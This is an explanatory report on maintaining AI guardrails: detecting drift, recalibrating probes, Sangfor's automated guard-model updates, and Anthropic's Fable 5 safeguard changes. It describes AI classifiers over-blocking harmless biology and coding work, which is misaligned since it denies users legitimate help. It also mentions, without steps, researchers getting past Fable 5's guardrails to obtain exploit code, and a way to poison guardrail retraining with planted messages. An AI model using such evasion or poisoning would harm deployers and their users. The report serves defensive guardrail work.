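If the 300 cases are spread evenly over ten categories, each category has only 30, and the guardrail could be missing nearly one in ten gambling requests. Lowering that limit to 1% in every category takes 3,000 forbidden cases. At an assumed five minutes for each case and its near-twin, writing them would take 250 hours, so the bank might do this only for categories where a miss would do serious harm. The limits also apply only to messages like those in the test, so they don't cover a kind of bet that nobody at the bank thought of.

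## How a guardrail goes out of date and how to notice

A guardrail that passes all the bank's tests in January can fail in June although nobody has edited it, because customers, policies and products change. Six kinds of change are worth watching for:

| What changes | Example at the bank | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| A known harm takes an unfamiliar form | Requests for investment tips arrive in a style that the guard model never saw in training | The output check blocks answers to questions that the input check allowed |
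| A new kind of harm appears in ordinary words | Customers ask how to bet on elections, and the policy has no gambling category | Conversations pile up on a subject missing from the training data |
| The product gains a function | The assistant can now open savings accounts | The logs contain tool calls that no rule or test case covers |
| The law or the company's policy changes | Lawyers extend the ban on investment advice to general remarks about bonds | Staff who apply the new text disagree with the guardrail's verdicts |
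| The mix of users changes | The bank starts serving Arabic speakers | The share of messages in each language shifts |
| The main model changes | The provider replaces the model behind the assistant | The share of blocked messages jumps or drops on the day of the update |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two causes most often defeat the guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. In one of the paper's real cases, a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. Software that looks for strange inputs misses such requests because their wording is ordinary.

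A change of policy may not show up in the traffic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the right response to the same input. If the lawyers extend the ban over a weekend, Monday's messages, scores and blocks may look like Friday's, but some verdicts that would have been right on Friday are now wrong. The compliance department has to tell the engineers, because software that only monitors traffic can't detect the change.

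A change in the mix of users can double a guardrail's miss rate even if it works as well as before for each group. In the hate speech test described earlier, Qwen3Guard missed 9% of hateful sentences in English and 63% in Arabic. If Arabic's share of the hateful messages rises from 1% to 20%, and the rest are in English, the overall miss rate goes from about 10% to 20%.

### Successive lists of risks

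Published lists of risks give a rough idea of the pace of change. Llama Guard had six categories in 2023. *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B*, a hosting company's page, lists 11 for the second version, and NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* covers the fourth version. OpenAI's free moderation service began with four kinds of harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*) and later expanded (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The security non-profit OWASP ranks the ten biggest risks to language model applications and has announced the third edition of its list (OWASP, 2026).

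| List | Date | Size | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 6 | |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Defamation, elections, abuse of tools that run code |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | None |
| OpenAI moderation | 2022 | 4 kinds of harm | |
| OpenAI moderation | September 2024 | 6 kinds, in 13 categories | Advice on illegal acts, with or without violence |
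| OWASP | 2023 | 10 | |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | November 2024 | 10 | Leaked system prompts, weaknesses in retrieval |
| OWASP, 2026 edition | August 2026 | 10 | Exposure of hidden context |

The counts exaggerate the growth a little, partly because later versions of Llama Guard separate violence and hate, which the first version treated as one category. OWASP's list always has ten entries, so changes in rank are more informative than the count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency, which covers damaging actions by models with too many tools or permissions, rose from sixth place to third in 2026. Unbounded consumption, where an application lets users run up huge computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth.

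Several additions followed new product functions. Meta added its code category for models that call tools, and OWASP (2024) added the retrieval entry because retrieval had become a core practice. Checks can lag behind new functions even when the list is up to date. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's service reads the values in a tool call and the tool's output, but not the tool's name, description or schema.

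The bank would not have learned about election bets from any of these lists. Llama Guard's elections category covers false information about voting, and OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on breaking the law, so it excludes legal betting. The lists also change more slowly than the threats a vendor encounters. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threat scenarios in two months of 2026, while OpenAI still has the 13 categories it had in September 2024. OpenAI's published test scores date from the same month and don't cover newer datasets or models, according to its *Omni moderation information for developers*.

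### Why misses are hard to see

The guardrail leaves a record that someone can review when it blocks a message, but nothing marks the mistake when it misses one, even if the bank still has the conversation. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a wrong "safe" label is always a miss and a wrong "unsafe" label is always a false alarm. All the misses are therefore among the allowed messages.

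On the bank's example day, about seven in ten blocked messages should have been allowed. An employee who reads the allowed messages finds only one in every 486 that should have been blocked.

The usual statistics can improve as the guardrail gets worse. If half of the 80 forbidden messages it used to catch start arriving in a form it doesn't recognise, blocks fall from 278 to 238 and misses rise from 20 to 60. Someone who watches only blocks would probably conclude that customers are behaving better.

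Public incident records can also understate a risk that teams work hard to control. The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten list was the first to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incident data. Prompt injection ranked first again, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low counts could also mean that experts overrate the risk.

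### Where warnings come from

Sangfor's security team collects new attack techniques from customer feedback, internal exercises, research papers and security forums, but it learns of new kinds of harm mainly from the companies that use its guardrail. *LiSA* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agents, where failures are sparse and feedback comes from occasional user reports.

The bank will learn of many false alarms through complaints and appeals. A sudden rise in successful appeals against one category is an early sign that an update has gone wrong. Misses rarely lead to complaints. A relative who sees the conversation might object, but by then the bank has usually missed other similar requests.

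Internal testing can find a problem before any customer does. Rerunning old cases after a change is a good way to find what broke, but it can't reveal a subject nobody thought to test. Outside reports from researchers, vendors or other banks help find those subjects. They tend to be general, so someone still has to check whether a reported problem affects this assistant.

To estimate how much the guardrail misses in real use, people have to label a random sample of the messages it allowed. Labelling 1,000 messages a week at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. At the example miss rate, the sample would contain about two misses. If the miss rate doubled, it would contain about four, but there is a 15% chance of finding four or more even in a week when the rate hasn't changed. The bank would therefore need to combine several weeks of samples before concluding that the rate had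 changed.

Staff can find more misses in the same time by also reading messages that scored just below the threshold or came in a new language. Part of the sample should stay random, because the guardrail may give a new kind of harm a very low score.

Software can help people choose which conversations to read. Measures of overall change are a poor guide because 50 betting requests among 10,000 messages barely affect an average. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that monitors aimed at harmful content detected targeted shifts that an overall measure missed. Sangfor's software looks for groups of conversations unlike the training data, and people then decide whether each group represents a new harm.

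### A new main model under an old threshold

A linear probe reads the main model's activations, so a new version of that model can change every score. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) measured what happens if nobody adjusts the probe or its threshold. Shire and Kim trained each probe on labelled harmful and harmless prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model with its successor and scored the same test prompts again. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated the test for two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

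The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. Eight of those ten are in a first group of nine cases, most of which replaced a raw model with its chat version, something a deployer would rarely do. The second group is more realistic because it consists mostly of new releases of chat models and further training steps. The rate at least doubled in two of that group's nine cases and fell by at least half in one. The groups also differ in data and input format, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

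In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the bank, that would mean about 1,500 wrongly blocked messages a day instead of 100. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because the old threshold was now effectively much lower.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. When one chat version of Mistral 7B replaced another, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms almost disappeared. Customers would have had less to complain about, even though the guardrail was missing most of the harmful prompts.

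A common health check would have missed both failures because it ignores the threshold. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, with 1 being perfect, and the result changed by no more than 0.006 in any case. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate to about 15% without changing the order of the prompts. Unlike the real updates, the simulated drift in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) destroyed the ranking, reducing a toxicity classifier to chance while its confidence stayed high.

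A better check is to keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, score them with the new model and count how many it flags. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this check detected 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on the ranking. It also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases.

Setting a new threshold on 1,000 of these stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group, without new labels. It didn't always restore the detection rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also be harmless. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

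The bank should therefore also keep some labelled harmful prompts, and a separate set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false alarms on the main test rose by only 17%, but it flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest about twice as often.

If a guard model reads only the customer's message, changing the bank's main model doesn't change its scores, but an update from the guard model's own vendor can. In 2024 OpenAI expected scores to be much more consistent across future moderation models, but it now warns in its manual that policies based on scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the service. Kang and colleagues also warn that guard models that learn to cover newer risks can forget common ones. The bank should rescore its stored messages after either kind of update.

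### Changed traffic and changed answers

Some systems decide only the cases they are confident about and pass the rest on, which statisticians call selective prediction. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify such systems. A statistical test on labelled examples establishes that, say, at least 90% of the decisions the system makes itself are right. The certificate is valid only for traffic that resembles those examples.

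To test this limit, the researchers used software that sorts requests to an assistant by topic. When they raised the share of requests that fit none of its topics from 6.25% in their original data to 30%, precision (the share of accepted decisions that were right) fell to 75.3%. They then reweighted the labelled examples to match the new traffic, counting each off-topic example 4.8 times and each of the others about 0.75 times. Precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When it had to estimate the new mix instead of being given it, it answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%.

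A second test kept the requests the same but turned some correct, confident decisions into errors, much as a policy change would. Reweighting can't help because the inputs haven't changed. When the change affected 2.5% of outcomes, a monitor detected it within 2,000 checks on the traffic only 11.3% of the time. With a 5% change, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. With a 10% change, the system could no longer certify any decisions.

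The monitor labelled only 5% of traffic, which makes its low detection rate less surprising. If that means 100 labels for 2,000 requests, an error rate that rises from 5% to 7.5% would produce seven or eight errors instead of five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A single test would need about 540 labelled decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

These percentages don't transfer directly to guardrails, because the researchers created the changes artificially and tested them on topic sorting. They also studied a comment moderator, but only with unchanged traffic. The difference between the two kinds of change still applies to guardrails. If the bank gains Arabic speakers, it can reweight its old test results, provided it has enough Arabic examples, but it needs new labels if its lawyers redefine investment advice.

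Precision can also fall when the guardrail is working exactly as before, because precision depends on the mix of messages. If the bank's share of forbidden messages halves to 0.5%, precision drops from 29% to 17% with the same recall and false-positive rate. The bank should therefore check those two rates before concluding that the guardrail has got worse.

Answering fewer cases is also more awkward for a guardrail, because every message still has to be allowed or blocked. If the bank's first check settled only 45.5% of 10,000 daily messages, the other 5,450 would need a second check. A policy-reading model could handle them at extra cost, while staff spending one minute on each would need about 91 hours a day.

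## Updating a guardrail: steps, cost and side effects

Suppose staff at the bank have read enough conversations to see that the assistant is helping customers bet on elections. The bank could block most of these requests within hours with a list of words, or spend a week or two retraining a guard model. The steps are much the same either way:

1. Confirm the gap. An engineer runs about 30 of the real conversations through the complete guardrail and checks that it lets them through. Sometimes the policy already covers the subject and the fault lies elsewhere, such as a length limit that cuts off the end of a message.
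2. Define it. The compliance department writes down what the assistant must not do and what it may still do, such as cancel a pending payment to a betting site.
3. Gather examples. Staff collect forbidden messages and harmless ones that use the same words, and set some of both aside for testing.
4. Change the rule, the policy text or the training set.
5. Run regression tests, which repeat old test cases to see whether the update broke something that worked.
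6. Release the new version and keep the old one ready in case it has to come back.
7. Watch the blocks, the appeals and a random sample of allowed messages for the next few weeks.
8. Retire whatever the update has made unnecessary.

Regression tests are most useful when both versions judge the same cases, because only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the versions disagree on 16 of 300 old cases, and the new one is wrong on 12 of those. If the two were equally good, the new version would be wrong on 12 or more of the 16 only about 4% of the time. The update has probably broken something, even though accuracy on the 300 cases fell by less than three percentage points.

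Old test cases include few everyday messages, so the bank should also run the new version silently on live traffic before letting it block any messages. If it would block 60 messages a day that the old version allows, an employee can read them in about 20 minutes and count how many are requests for betting help.

The last step, deleting the temporary keyword rule, is easy to forget. If the bank blocks "prediction market" while it prepares something better, the rule will keep blocking customers who use the phrase when asking about a pending payment. Before deleting the rule, the engineer can switch it off in a test to see whether any forbidden messages get through. The bank should keep a copy, since an auditor may later ask why the assistant blocked a particular customer.

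### The same change in a rule, a policy and a guard model

The fourth step accounts for most of the difference in cost. The times below for rules and policies are rough estimates. The times for guard models are based on the experience of Sangfor, the Chinese company whose guardrail missed a bank's gambling requests.

| | Explicit rule | Written policy | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff change | A condition or word list | A few paragraphs of text | Labelled examples, then the model's weights |
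| Examples needed | A dozen or so, for testing | Perhaps 100, mostly for testing | Thousands, mostly for training |
| What to retest | The rule and any others it may interact with | Every category in the same request | Every category and every threshold |
| Time until it works | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | About a day to two weeks |
| Likely side effect | Blocks harmless messages that share its words | Changes verdicts in neighbouring categories | Gets worse at older categories |

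Rules are quick to add, but Ming and colleagues point out that an attack in a new form matches none of the rules written for earlier attacks. Systems that compare new messages with stored attacks have a similar weakness, because someone has to encounter an attack before the system can store it.

A policy edit takes little work up front but makes every request slightly longer. The 300-token gambling category adds 3 million tokens a day at 10,000 messages a day. Retraining a guard model takes more work up front but adds no tokens to later requests.

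The bank can use all three in turn. It could load a word list on Monday, replace it with a new policy category on Wednesday, and add examples to the guard model's next training set if betting requests keep coming. The word list would wrongly block some customers for two days, but that seems acceptable because it would also stop most of the betting tips during that time.

### Sangfor's automated updates

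Sangfor used to update its guard model by hand. When the company's security team found a new threat, analysts examined it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained the model, studied its errors and repeated the process until the results were good enough. Each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle three or four a month. In August 2026, Ming and colleagues described an automated pipeline that has done most of this work since April. It takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work.

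Each update starts with a written description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Staff collect these themselves if the threat is a familiar harm in unusual wording. For new kinds of harm in ordinary wording, which customers usually report first, a novelty detector also searches the live traffic. It compares the meaning of each conversation with that of the training examples, finds the ten most similar ones, and averages the distances:

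novelty = (1/10) × the sum of (1 − similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

The software sets the cut-off so that about 1% of the training examples would count as novel when compared with the rest. It groups the conversations above the cut-off and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. It recalculates the cut-off after each update, so a subject that the guard model has learned no longer counts as novel.

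The minimum of 30 saves staff from reading a lot of odd but harmless conversations, but it delays the alert for rare harms. If customers asked for election bets 20 times a day, the group could reach 30 on the second day. At one request a week, it would take about seven months.

Three language models from different companies then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the update covers a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples are on the same subject as the harmful ones. In the gambling update, for instance, one harmless example is a question about how financial institutions can detect illegal flows of money. When the update covers unusual wording, the pipeline rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that style so the guard model doesn't learn to treat the style itself as harmful.

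A language model checks each label against the boundary that staff drew for this threat. Asking it only "Is this harmful?" works badly, because a betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their words. Another check applies to the whole batch and sends it back if, for example, its examples of a new style cover only a few kinds of harm.

Next, the pipeline drops many of the examples that the current guard model already handles well. The model classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the model gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The pipeline keeps every hard example and some easy ones, keeping a higher proportion of the easy ones from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the model classifies better.

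The update for role-play requests shows why easy examples matter. The published totals imply that about 1,100 of the hard examples were harmless and 570 were harmful, because the old model wrongly blocked many harmless requests. Training on the hard examples alone overcorrected this tendency, and recall fell from 97% to 89%. Adding about 275 easy harmless examples and 285 easy harmful ones brought recall back to 98%. Training on all 4,000 examples gave nearly the same F1 as training on this selection of 2,235, so the main benefit of selecting examples is a smaller training set.

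The pipeline releases a new model if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the pipeline generates new training data. A model between these two cases gets an extra round of training that penalises misses more than false alarms, which two of the six published updates needed. After a second failure, the pipeline refers the threat to staff.

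The 5-point limit compares each version only with the one before, so a category could lose four points in each of several updates without stopping a release. The bank should also compare each new version with the best past score.

### Before and after six updates

Ming and colleagues report six of the updates in detail. These are the F1 scores of Sangfor's model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and of three larger guard models that received no updates:

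| Threat | Sangfor, March | Sangfor, right after the update | Sangfor, after all six | Qwen3Guard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese wording | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 55.4% | 88.8% | 66.7% |
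| Gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 63.2% | 84.2% | 28.8% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 68.3% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 52.2% |

The updates fixed different kinds of mistakes. In the gambling test, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. In the role-play test, the March model already caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, and the update cut that false-positive rate to 1.7%. So although Ming and colleagues list role-play as a new threat, that update mostly removed false alarms. The March model's score of 84% is also misleadingly high, since a model that flagged every message in this test would score about 80%.

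Some of the other March scores are probably too low. Ming and colleagues built the tests partly from messages that the guardrail had got wrong in real use, so the March model would do better on an ordinary sample. The scores after the updates may be slightly too high, because the pipeline seems to have used the same tests to decide whether each model was ready for release.

The comparison with other guard models is also less fair than it looks, because Sangfor's categories follow Chinese content rules and Llama Guard 3 has no category for false claims about which country a city belongs to. Llama Guard 3's score of 0.9% mostly reflects this difference in policy. The table does support the more modest conclusion that a deployer with an unusual category can't expect a general guard model to cover it.

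The final Sangfor model scored between 92% and 97% on three sets of attacks based on other researchers' published methods. It beat Qwen3Guard 8B by 94% to 61% on one set and was about level with it on the other two. When Ming and colleagues repeated the six updates on three other base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, those models also scored above 95% on every new threat. The researchers built the pipeline they are evaluating, and some of them work at Sangfor, but they have published the test sets, so others can check the results.

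### Hours, labour and the backlog

The hours for both methods are elapsed time, so they don't show how much labour the pipeline saves. Ming and colleagues put the human effort at about two hours per update with the pipeline but give no such figure for the manual method. They also say that the pipeline takes roughly a fifth of the time, which is true when a 16-hour pipeline update is compared with a 90-hour manual one, but the proportion rises to 40% when the manual update takes 40 hours.

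After the two hours of human work, writing the examples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. The extra round of training adds eight hours. Training uses eight high-end GPUs, so an ordinary update needs 48 GPU-hours and one with the extra round needs 112. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $140 or $340, plus the fees for the models that write the examples. Staff time probably costs more than the GPUs, even with the pipeline.

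The number of updates matters more than the cost of each. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor found 15 threats that needed an update, or about 7.5 a month. A team that handles 3.5 a month would fall behind by four each month. After six months, 24 threats would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost seven months. The pipeline would handle the same 7.5 threats in 120 to 180 hours a month, so it would be idle most of the time. Staff would spend about 15 hours a month confirming them.

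This backlog is hypothetical, because Sangfor's old process might have found fewer threats. A team can also combine similar threats or leave the least harmful ones alone. Even so, slightly faster labelling would not close the gap between 3.5 and 7.5.

The pipeline closed 14 of the 15 threats without handing them to staff. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went to the security team. Ming and colleagues explain that the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The pipeline therefore helps least in the languages where guardrails already miss the most. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet train the guard model to detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

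A deployer may gain more by noticing a gap sooner than by closing it faster. Suppose the bank's assistant answers 20 election-betting requests a day. Cutting the update from 65 hours to 20 would prevent about 38 of these answers, while noticing the gap 30 days earlier would prevent 600.

### Forgetting old categories

Retraining can make a guard model worse at categories it used to handle well, because all categories share the same weights. If the bank trains its model only on gambling examples, each step changes the weights to reduce errors on gambling, and no example corrects the model if the same change makes it miss threats of violence. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Astroware observed it when it trained a copy of HaloGuard 2.0 on new answers alone.

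Ming and colleagues avoid the problem by retraining the original base model for each update, using the examples from all the updates so far. If an update goes wrong, Sangfor can return to the previous version, and no trace of the bad training remains. F1 fell by no more than 0.6 points for any threat between its own update and the end of the sixth update.

On six general safety tests, the final model's scores ranged from 0.2 points below the March model's to 3 points above. The score on one of them, OpenAI's moderation test, fell by four points after the gambling update but later recovered most of the loss. The published release criteria cover only earlier threats, so they would not have blocked an update that caused a larger drop on this test.

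Full retraining takes longer as examples accumulate. Each update adds 2,000 to 2,800 examples, so 90 updates a year would add 180,000 to 250,000 to the March model's roughly 200,000 training records. If Sangfor trains on all of them together, the training time could double within a year, from six hours to about 12, which is still easily manageable for a small model.

Mo and colleagues, who also built the GuardZoo benchmark, propose adding specialist guard models instead, each covering one area, such as cybersecurity or physical harm. Their system, RouteGuard, uses a small language model called the router to read each conversation and send it to one or more specialists. If the router finds nothing suspicious, the system labels the conversation safe without sending it to any specialist. To cover a new area, the developer trains a new specialist, leaves the old ones unchanged, and updates the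 router with a 20% sample of examples from all areas.

Mo and colleagues tested this by introducing five areas one after another. Ordinary guard models trained on each new area in turn became worse at naming the category of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. But training on the new area alone is the method most likely to cause forgetting, so it was a weak baseline. When they trained Qwen3Guard 8B on all the areas at once, its average F1 for naming categories was 70.5%, compared with 71.0% for the largest RouteGuard.

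RouteGuard needs less training than full retraining and is about as accurate. Its specialists have only 0.6 billion parameters each, and some do very well. The one for actions by AI agents scored 94%, while a single model of the same size that covered every area scored 81%. Because the old specialists don't change, their thresholds also stay valid for the messages that still reach them.

The router is the weak point because it is a single model that changes with every new area, so it can forget too. If it stops recognising threats of violence, it may not send them to any specialist, even if the specialist for threats works well. The developer also has to keep a sample of old examples, and every suspicious message now goes through at least two models.

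The bank should probably retrain the full guard model, since that is simpler and takes six hours on eight GPUs. Specialists make more sense if the full model is expensive to train, or if separate teams maintain separate categories and want to release updates on their own schedules.

### Why a person still confirms each threat

Ming and colleagues deliberately require the security team to confirm a threat before Sangfor's pipeline starts an update, although the pipeline could start one as soon as the novelty detector found 30 similar conversations.

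Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. If a bank launches a student account, its detector may find hundreds of questions about the account that are unlike anything in the training data. The detector can measure how unusual these questions are, but whether the assistant should answer them depends on the bank's policy.

Another reason is that the messages come from customers, or people posing as them. If 30 similar messages were enough to retrain the guardrail, anyone could influence what it blocks by sending 30. A group with a grudge could try to make it block ordinary complaints.

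The pipeline also multiplies early mistakes. It turns about 30 examples into 2,000 harmful ones, so if it imitated each equally, one wrong example would lead to about 67 wrong ones in the training set. The later checks might not catch them, because the checking model uses the description that staff confirmed at the start.

Confirmation takes two hours of work, but the wait for it can be longer. A threat the detector finds on Friday evening may not be confirmed until Monday, a delay longer than the whole automated part of an ordinary update. For severe risks, a deployer could have someone on call, or let the software switch on a temporary block that expires unless a person approves it.

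A person who confirms only the start of an update never sees most of the training data. The bank could have someone read 100 of the 4,000 generated examples before training, which would take about half an hour at 20 seconds each. Ming and colleagues describe people stepping in only at confirmation and after repeated failure, but they also mention a release review, so someone may also check the finished model.

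### Claude Fable 5 in June: more blocking after one report

Anthropic's updates to Claude Fable 5 show how an update can change the balance between misses and false alarms. The company released the model on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic, the US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's guardrails. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

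On June 12, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested could also write the attack code. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work, which fell within the safety margin of probably harmless requests. It still trained a new classifier to block the reported method, and says the classifier does so in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

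Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but neither the company nor Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says how many. Anthropic also says that weaker models would do what the classifier blocks, so the update probably did little to reduce the actual danger. The company still had a strong reason to accept more false alarms while its best models were off the market. The 99% figure applies to only one method and doesn't show how well the classifier handles others.

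The episode led Anthropic to propose a common way to rate such reports, and it is drafting this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft's four criteria are how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it requires, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon report would have scored low on the first criterion. A deployer with a backlog of updates could use the same criteria to decide which to make first.

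### Claude Fable 5 in August: fewer blocks in biology

Claude Fable 5's biology guardrail was deliberately very broad at launch. The alternative would have been to delay the model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that the guardrail stopped some users' sessions mid-task over harmless requests.

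Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. In August, it announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 itself now usually answers questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but professional research questions still go to a weaker model.

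The 85% figure alone doesn't prove that the classifier became more accurate, since raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could help either medicine or weapons). But it doesn't report a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the update removed, if any. A real improvement is plausible because the new rules are detailed, and the old classifier had never been trained to distinguish most harmless biology from dangerous biology.

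The update came about two months after launch. Until then, teachers, students and doctors faced false alarms that Anthropic had expected from the start. A deployer that plans to launch with a broad block and narrow it later should set a date for the first revision and decide who will work on it.

### What has changed since August

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with the same biology guardrails. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its cybersecurity guardrails now let all users search source code for flaws but still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. Depending on what the Amazon researchers asked for, this may allow some of the work that the June classifier was meant to block, in which case part of the June update lasted about two months.

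Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to have far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5, a less capable model. It kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. An increase in a model's capability can therefore offset part of the reduction in false alarms from a better classifier.

Guardrails can also lower a model's performance on unrelated tasks. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 scored lower because its cybersecurity guardrails reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, which receives flagged requests. Regression tests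 should therefore cover the fallback model as well as the main one.

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong guardrails in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can reduce false alarms for these users by checking who they are.

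## Who is responsible for keeping guardrails current

A deployer's guardrails can change without the deployer doing anything. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was under US export controls, Anthropic retrained the model's cybersecurity classifier, and every company building on the model got more false alarms. Anthropic warns that what its classifiers block may change again as it learns from their use. The bank can't veto such a change or expect Anthropic to enforce the bank's own rules.

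Four groups can change what a guardrail does, and each lacks something the others have:

| | Can change | Usually can't see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The main model and the guardrails built into its service | The bank's policy and customer records |
| Deployer (the bank) | Its written policy, rules, permissions, thresholds and choice of tools | The weights and training data of models it rents |
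| Guardrail vendor | The guard model and its categories | Traffic that customers don't share |
| Maintainers of open tools | The published code, models and sample policies | Who uses them, and in which version |

Suppose the bank rents its main model from a developer, buys a guard model from a vendor and connects the two with an open toolkit. Betting on elections is legal in some places, so the developer has no reason to block questions about it. The vendor's gambling category covers only illegal gambling. The toolkit includes a check for off-topic requests, but the bank has to supply the topics. The bank's compliance department sees "gambling" on the vendor's list and doesn't write its own category. As a result, the assistant recommends betting sites even though all four parties have done what they promised.

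The bank could spot this gap in advance if the vendor published what its guardrail leaves out. Anthropic does this for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which don't cover general financial crime or scams that don't involve malware. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

Many deployers leave upkeep to someone else. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among companies that use high-risk AI systems. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the supplier of the technology and the organisation that uses it have to share the responsibility, which no single party can carry.

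Shared responsibility works only if each task has one owner. The bank should own everything that depends on its policy, because nobody else knows the policy. For each risk category, it can write down who looks for misses, who fixes them and how quickly. Its contract with the vendor should include exact definitions of the categories, advance notice of updates, and a few weeks on the old version while the bank runs its regression tests. A small bank may not get these terms from a large developer, in which case it has to rerun its tests whenever it notices a change.

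### China's standard GB/T 45654-2025

Chinese regulators have gone furthest in putting numbers on upkeep. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these minimum requirements:

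| What the provider maintains | Minimum | Update at least |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Once a week |
| Test questions on all risks | 2,000 | Once a month |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Once a month |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Once a month |
| Classification models | Cover all 31 risks | No interval given |

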